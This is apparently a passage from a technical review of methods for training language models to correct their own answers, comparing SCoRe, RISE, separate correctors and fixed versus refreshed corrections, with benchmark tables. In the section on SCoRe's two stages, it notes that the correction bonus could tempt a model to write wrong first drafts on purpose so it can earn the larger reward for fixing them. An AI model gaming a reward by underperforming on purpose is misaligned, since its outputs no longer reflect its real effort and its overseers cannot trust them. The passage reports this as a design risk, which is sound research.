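The sharpest contrast comes from programming. Kumar and colleagues, who developed the reinforcement learning method SCoRe, trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP's short Python tasks. They tested it on MBPP-R, where it repairs incorrect programs written by PaLM 2, another Google model, and on HumanEval, where it writes a program and then revises it.

| Training | PaLM 2's programs repaired | Own draft right | Own second answer right | Change in points |
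|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| Wrong–right pairs | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

Pair training nearly matched SCoRe at correcting programs written by PaLM 2. When each model corrected its own programs, the pair-trained model fixed 7 and broke 10, while the SCoRe-trained model fixed 25 and broke 5.

The researchers take this as evidence for using on-policy drafts in training, but the two tests differ in other ways. MBPP-R contains only wrong programs, so it cannot show a high break rate, and its tasks are more like the training tasks than HumanEval's are. A model can also fix many of PaLM 2's programs by substituting its own answer, as it can with Wu and colleagues' planted errors, but this rarely fixes the model's own mistakes. The test with old and current drafts gives clearer evidence of distribution shift.

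### What this means for a separate corrector

If the drafter is a separate, frozen model, training the corrector does not change the drafts. Fixed pairs then still resemble the drafts the corrector will see, as long as new questions resemble the training questions and the drafter had not already learned the training answers. The corrector also can't raise its score by improving the first answer, which removes one cause of collapse, but it can still learn to copy the draft.

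Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, used MBPP to compare a single model fine-tuned on fixed examples with a separate corrector trained by Welleck and colleagues' method. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the single model's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 44.4% when it revised its drafts. The separate corrector raised accuracy from 43.8% to 48.8%, with a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 14%. The advantage did not carry over to two other small models, for which the separate corrector changed accuracy by −1.8 and +0.6 points.

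Distribution shift returns if the corrector runs several times, because each output becomes the next draft. When Kumar and colleagues let the pair-trained Gemini revise up to ten times, it did not improve after the second answer. Exploration, as in Welleck and colleagues' method, would add the corrector's own outputs to the training data as drafts.

An updated drafter makes different errors, and fewer of them, so its accuracy can exceed the corrector's break-even point (62% for the pair-trained model on MATH).

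In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments, while a second model, the critic, wrote feedback on each attempt. They sorted the failures by cause and found that the most common causes changed between the early and late stages of training.

Freezing the critic instead of training it alongside the model lowered the average score over four environments by 8.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Both results were slightly below those of reinforcement learning with no critic. However, the frozen critic seems never to have learned to critique well, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of going stale from the effect of starting untrained. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) isolates staleness better. After one round of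 joint training, its evaluator improved more from training on the updated model's answers than on the original model's, and further training on the original answers could make it worse. Critics and evaluators don't write corrections, but like correctors, they have to recognise the current drafter's mistakes.

### SCoRe's two stages

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe to address both failures. The model trains on its own current drafts, so its drafts don't drift away from the training data. Two stages of reinforcement learning discourage it from leaving every draft unchanged.

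In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first drafts close to what the original model would have written. The model can't do well by writing better first drafts, so it has to learn to correct them.

In the second stage, both answers earn rewards. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the draft and the second answer are right, and 0 otherwise. The draft earns r₁, and the second answer earns

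r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10

Turning a wrong draft into a right answer therefore scores 11 points, and turning a right draft into a wrong answer scores −10. Keeping a right answer right scores 1, and failing twice scores 0. For any given draft, a right second answer scores 11 points more than a wrong one. Without the bonus, the difference would be 1 point.

The bonus could lead a model to write wrong drafts so that it can earn a reward of 11 by correcting them. SCoRe avoids rewarding this directly by applying the bonus only to the second answer, while the draft earns more if it is correct.

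On MATH, SCoRe had a fix rate of 14.5% and a break rate of 2.3%, so its break-even point is 86%. The table shows the results of changing parts of the method.

| Version | Draft right | Second answer right | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
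| Reinforcement learning on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Replacing reinforcement learning in the second stage lowered final accuracy by 6.0 points, more than removing the first stage (3.0) or the bonus (1.8). The 1.8-point drop amounts to only nine problems. SCoRe's final accuracy was 10.2 points higher than pair training's, but 7.6 of those points came from better drafts.

In some SCoRe experiments, the researchers added fixed drafts sampled from the original model, and they report substantial benefits when training data were limited. The model still wrote new second answers to these drafts and received rewards for those answers.

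### SCoRe on other models

SCoRe's first stage failed on small open models. When Cho and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the reward fell to zero. When Qwen's second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the draft 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the two answers are that similar, a penalty that keeps the draft from changing during training also keeps the second answer from changing. Training became stable after the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to write second answers that differed from its drafts.

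Their own method drops the penalty and gives the whole exchange a reward of r₂ − 0.5r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests passed by the draft and the correction. It raised Qwen's accuracy from 45.0% to 54.2%. Its fix rate of 20% equalled the separate corrector's, but it broke only 4% of correct programs. The formula gives a reward of 1 for failing and then succeeding and only 0.5 for succeeding twice, yet the drafts were no worse than those of most other methods.

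In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with SCoRe. Average first-answer accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. They also gave each model a right answer along with another model's argument for a wrong one. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the arguments, Qwen kept the right answer 30.6% of the time before SCoRe and 26.9% after it. Gemma kept it 7.2% of the time before and 7.9% after.

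SCoRe's training includes only a request to look for errors and no counterarguments, so this tests whether the training transfers. Models did much better after training on arguments they had written against their own answers. Qwen kept 78.0% of its correct answers and Gemma kept 63.1%, and both still accepted about three-quarters of the correct arguments.

### RISE: current drafts with corrections from elsewhere

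Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, take a middle course called RISE. It uses the learner's own drafts, like SCoRe, but trains on written corrections. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model attempts each problem several times in a row, with an instruction after each attempt that the answer is wrong.
2. A stronger teacher reads the attempts and writes a better answer. Alternatively, the model samples 16 answers itself and the method takes the best.
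3. The model trains on these corrections, with more weight on those that score well compared with other attempts at the same problem.

The next round collects drafts from the improved model. Training then restarts from the base model on the pairs from every round so far.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics problems. The third column is for a majority vote over five independent answers, and the last is for a majority vote over five successive answers, each written after the model had read earlier ones.

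| Model and training | One answer | Five independent | Five successive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 10.5% | 22.8% | 11.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, two rounds, teacher | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B, one round, teacher | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B, one round, own best samples | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, one round, own best samples | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |

Models trained on a teacher's corrections did better by revising than by answering five times independently, but those trained on their own best samples did worse by revising. On the harder MATH problems, Llama 2 scored 10.4% with either method, even when trained on a teacher's corrections, though Mistral again did much better by revising. The paper reports that Mistral gained 6.6 points over five turns after training on its own samples, but the scores in the same table differ by only 2.7 points.

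The gains do not come from the teacher's answers alone. When Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the teacher's correct answers without the drafts, it reached 34.0% after five successive attempts. They also found that training on corrections of the learner's own drafts worked better than training only on expert data, which shows how to repair another model's mistakes.

RISE tells the model that its answer is wrong even when the answer is right, at least in tests without an answer checker. The vote limits the harm, since one needless change can't outvote several earlier answers that agree. A developer who showed users only the latest answer would not have this protection.

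### Whether to keep refreshing the corrections

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and refreshed corrections directly in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*. They trained Qwen3 32B to obey instructions about how it reasons, such as reasoning in Chinese or avoiding commas. An editor built from simple programs and GPT-5 finds the first violation and replaces it, usually changing only a token or two. The model then continues from the corrected text, and this repeats until the whole answer complies.

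One version used a fixed set of edits to the original model's reasoning. Another used new edits collected from the current model throughout training. Both applied the correction loss only to the edited tokens. A third used the fixed set but trained on the model's own text as well as the edits. The first three rows give the share of responses that followed the instruction.

| Test | Untrained | Fixed edits, loss on all text | Fixed edits, loss on edits | Refreshed edits |
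|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from training | 13% | 40% | 87% | 97% |
| The same instructions, new kind of question | 21% | 57% | 97% | 95% |
| New instructions | 2% | 5% | 68% | 34% |
| Olympiad mathematics, no instruction | 61% | 61% | 57% | 59% |

Refreshing the edits raised compliance by 10 points on familiar instructions but halved it on new ones. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that refreshed edits concentrate on the few violations the model still makes, while the fixed set keeps the full variety of its original mistakes. On the familiar instructions, restricting the loss to the edits made a larger difference than refreshing them, raising compliance from 40% to 87% with the same data.

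*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) makes a similar case for fixed drafts in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's predictions on the student's own text. It argues that text sampled once from the initial student is often better than text sampled afresh at every step. In its experiments, the fresh samples grew longer and used words such as "wait" and "but" increasingly often, eventually more than the teacher did. Both studies took their fixed drafts from the learner itself, so their results support reusing a learner's old drafts but not training on another model's.

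Refreshed edits also left a model poor at noticing its mistakes. In another experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues taught Qwen3 32B to draft an answer, check it against a requirement such as a forbidden word, and revise it if necessary. The editor corrected faulty reviews as well as faulty answers. Of 631 drafts that broke the requirement, the trained model flagged and revised 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it fixed about 11% of the faulty drafts.
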